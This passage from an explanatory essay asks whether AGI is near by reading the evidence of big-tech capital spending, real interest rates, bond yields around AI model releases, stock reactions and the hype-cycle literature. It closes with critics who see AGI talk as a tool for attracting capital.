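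Capital spending shows what executives expect to sell, and they can consider it worthwhile without expecting AGI. If, for illustration, $740 billion of equipment lasts five years and has to earn a return of 10% a year, it must bring in about $195 billion a year after running costs. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX had combined revenue of $645 billion in the third quarter, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, or about $2.6 trillion a year. A useful product that increased that revenue by 8% would be roughly enough.

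If spending continues at the same rate for five years, the equipment would then have to bring in about $975 billion a year. Annual spending could also rise, to as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to Bank of America. One year of this spending could be justified without AGI, but several years would require AI products worth far more than today's.

Shareholders already seem less convinced than executives. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report. After paying for running costs and investment, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were together short by $45.2 billion in the quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's shares fell furthest, partly because its managers admitted that AI answers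 did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. This gives reason to doubt Alphabet's profits but little reason to doubt that AGI is near.

Revenue is better evidence than spending, because customers are paying for something that exists. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, concludes from the same results that demand for AI is strong. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in a year, to $46 billion a quarter, and Microsoft's grew 48%. However, some customers are AI developers spending investors' money, so part of this revenue also depends on expectations.

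Neither measure shows how much work AI does. A company can pay for AI tools that its staff rarely use. AI's share of American working hours in 2024 and Claude Code's share of GitHub commits in early 2026 were each only a few per cent, though both have probably grown since.

### What interest rates say about AGI

Bond markets may show more clearly than spending does whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if markets expect this. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, and those who expect to be richer would rather borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push rates up.

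Chow and his co-authors count AI as transformative if it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or if it causes human extinction. A standard formula gives the effect on rates:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to a year later. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

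Real rates have never been near 31% in modern bond markets. Halperin told Roytburg in September 2026 that they had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres. But if investors believed some AI leaders' forecasts of 5 or 10% growth, he would expect real rates near 10%.

Chow and colleagues argued in an earlier online post that low interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years mean either that traders are right to consider transformative AI unlikely over that period, or that they are badly underestimating its likelihood. Traders have weak incentives to correct such an error. A bet against long-term bonds can lose money for years before it pays, and a trader who correctly predicted extinction could not collect the winnings.

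Some evidence supports the link between growth and real interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, years with higher real rates came before decades of faster growth. But these decades overlap, so there are far fewer independent cases than data points, and none involved growth close to 30%.

Low rates are also much better evidence against near-certainty than against a moderate chance. Suppose that, before a bond pays out, AI may kill everyone or make everyone so rich that the repayment no longer matters. Lenders who think so will want extra interest:

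extra interest per year = −ln(1 − chance) / years until the bond pays out

| Chance of either outcome before the bond pays out | Extra interest, 10-year bond | Extra interest, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 50% chance of AGI within ten years would have an obvious effect on interest rates. A 20% chance within thirty years would add only 0.7 percentage points, which nobody could confidently separate from the effects of government borrowing and central bank policy. Investors could also be sure that AGI is coming and still expect its economic effects to arrive slowly.

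Some economists doubt that faster growth would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that economic growth can take different forms. If growth meant more of what people already buy, each extra purchase would matter less to them. But if it brought a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save heavily to afford it, which would push rates down.

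The effect also depends on who gets the gains. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' jobs and richer households control more of the AI. The expectation alone pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16%. In Maresca's later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe loans instead falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. If the direction of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check, a low rate is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

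### Bond yields after model releases

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracked US government bond yields, the returns that buyers get at current prices, around the release of leading AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average between 15 trading days before a release and 15 trading days after. They should have risen if each release had made explosive growth or catastrophe seem closer.

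The fall also appears in the July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which covers a larger sample of 30 release dates up to December 2025. They compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years, and falls as large were rare around the random dates. But when they widened the window to 30 trading days on each side of a release and corrected for having tested many bonds, the result could have been chance. The falls mostly came around the 17 releases that coincided with the Metaculus forecast for AGI moving to an earlier date.

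Halperin takes the falling yields to mean that the releases disappointed investors on average. Investors may have expected more than forecasters did, but the size of the effect makes this reading hard to accept. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 3 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 3%, or about 46% over 20 years, and few surveys of any group have found such a belief. In the same model, the yields could instead reflect a fall of 0.6 to 3 percentage points in expected yearly growth, but a 3-point fall would wipe out all the growth a rich country normally has.

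Björkegren then added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. Using a different set of releases from the 2026 paper, he found no clear difference between those that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back. Investors may care more about who will profit from a model than about how close it brings AGI.

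Kung, Paron and a colleague argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI could also lower yields by making government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax but spends only a little more. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, unless Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts. On this explanation, falling yields are a sign of mild optimism. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

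### The stock market in September

On 8 September 2026, the first day of trading after Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, rose by 15%, and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose by 2%. Gil Luria, the analyst who had said that Astra put OpenAI back in the lead, told Roytburg that traders were responding by buying shares in the companies most dependent on OpenAI. He thought they sold Nvidia shares to raise the money.

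That would be a reaction to OpenAI's position in the industry, and it would make sense whether or not Astra was AGI. Astra had already been out for five days by 8 September, so that day's price changes could hardly measure what investors thought of the model itself.

Even investors convinced that AGI had arrived might not have bid up Nvidia's shares. Chow and colleagues explain that faster growth would raise companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. A profit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 today at a rate of 3%, but only $15 at 10%. Fear of a catastrophe would lower share prices further.

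Halperin expects the next five years to bring a boom twice as fast and twice as hard as the dot-com boom, but not a singularity.

### The hype cycle

Since 1995, the research and consulting firm Gartner has used its "hype cycle" to describe how expectations of a new technology shoot up to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Commentators who say that AI is at the peak usually mean that a fall comes next.

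Few technologies seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the company's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and thought that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies listed, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had passed through anything like the whole cycle. Dozens appeared for only one year. This is one person's judgement, but the engineering researchers Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer also found poor matches between the curve and real technologies in 2010, and Steinert revisited the problem with Ozgur Dedehayir in 2016. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) reports in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that other scholars have called the cycle a folk theory.

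A peak is also hard to recognise until it has passed. Many users found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025, which could easily have looked like the start of the trough, but over the following year the four big companies nearly doubled their quarterly capital spending.

Even someone who correctly identified the peak of expectations would know little about AGI. The curve has no dates, and it tracks what people expect of a technology, not what it can do. Public opinion of self-driving cars was near its lowest point shortly before Waymo's ridership grew tenfold. Technologies that never work can also have a peak, so reaching one is weak evidence of whether a technology will succeed.

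### Promises that attract money

Sociologists who study expectations treat a promise as a possible cause of the thing promised. A promise attracts money and researchers, their results make the promise more believable, and that attracts more of both. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of a 2020 OpenAI paper reporting that language models improved predictably as they got larger. The claim encouraged people to build larger models, and the success of ChatGPT then strengthened the claim.

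Heavy investment can bring AGI nearer even if it is only a weak sign that AGI is near. In the version of Davidson's model that measures effort in computing power, a company that buys more chips can make more attempts at AGI. This helps only if computing power is what researchers lack. Money can't guarantee that somebody will have a missing idea, and it may draw people away from the approach that would have worked. Funding can also collapse after a broken promise, as it did for AI in the 1970s.

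Belsunces Gonçalves thinks AGI benefits from "deep hype", his term for a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, which nobody can check in the present. He lists uncertainties that help to keep it going, including what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and fades if the product fails. For example, if a new insulin fails in a trial, its makers find it hard to recover. But if a chatbot fails, the promise of AGI remains intact, because the chatbot's makers never said it was AGI.

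He considers venture capital central to the process because venture investors seek companies that may grow enormously and are willing to fund them before they make a profit. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, with AGI research as one stated purpose.

The idea fits undated claims well, such as Altman's statement that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, but fits dated forecasts such as Musk's and Amodei's badly, because anyone can check them. Belsunces Gonçalves also chose his examples from statements by AGI's promoters, so they show how the promise works but not whether such promises usually fail.

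### Who benefits, and who is right

The AI Now Institute describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon cure diseases and solve climate change, almost any sacrifice now can seem justified. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has argued for building more data centres despite their emissions because, he says, AI is more likely than human cooperation to solve climate change. The institute also thinks that companies need AGI to seem always close so that investors will keep funding larger models, which strengthens the few firms that can afford them.

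In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI a vague label that helps technology leaders attract capital and avoid accountability. They connect the label with Stargate, the huge data-centre project announced at the White House in January 2025, and with an attempt in Congress to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. They advise anyone who hears a promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

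These critics give good reasons to expect a lot of talk about AGI whether or not it is near, so the amount of talk is nearly worthless as evidence. But explaining why people make a claim does not show that it is false. Victorian railway promoters were right that trains would transform Britain, even though they had shares to sell.

The critics also make technical arguments. Hanna and Bender say that a chatbot's skill at predicting words does not qualify it to run social services or do science unaided. The AI Now Institute cites the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey. These arguments do bear on whether AGI is near, though AI has advanced considerably in mathematics since both critiques appeared.

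Much of what the critics want does not depend on whether AGI is near. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive in 2028 can agree that a few companies should not control it, or that a city should not put off housing homeless people in the hope that a machine will solve the problem.
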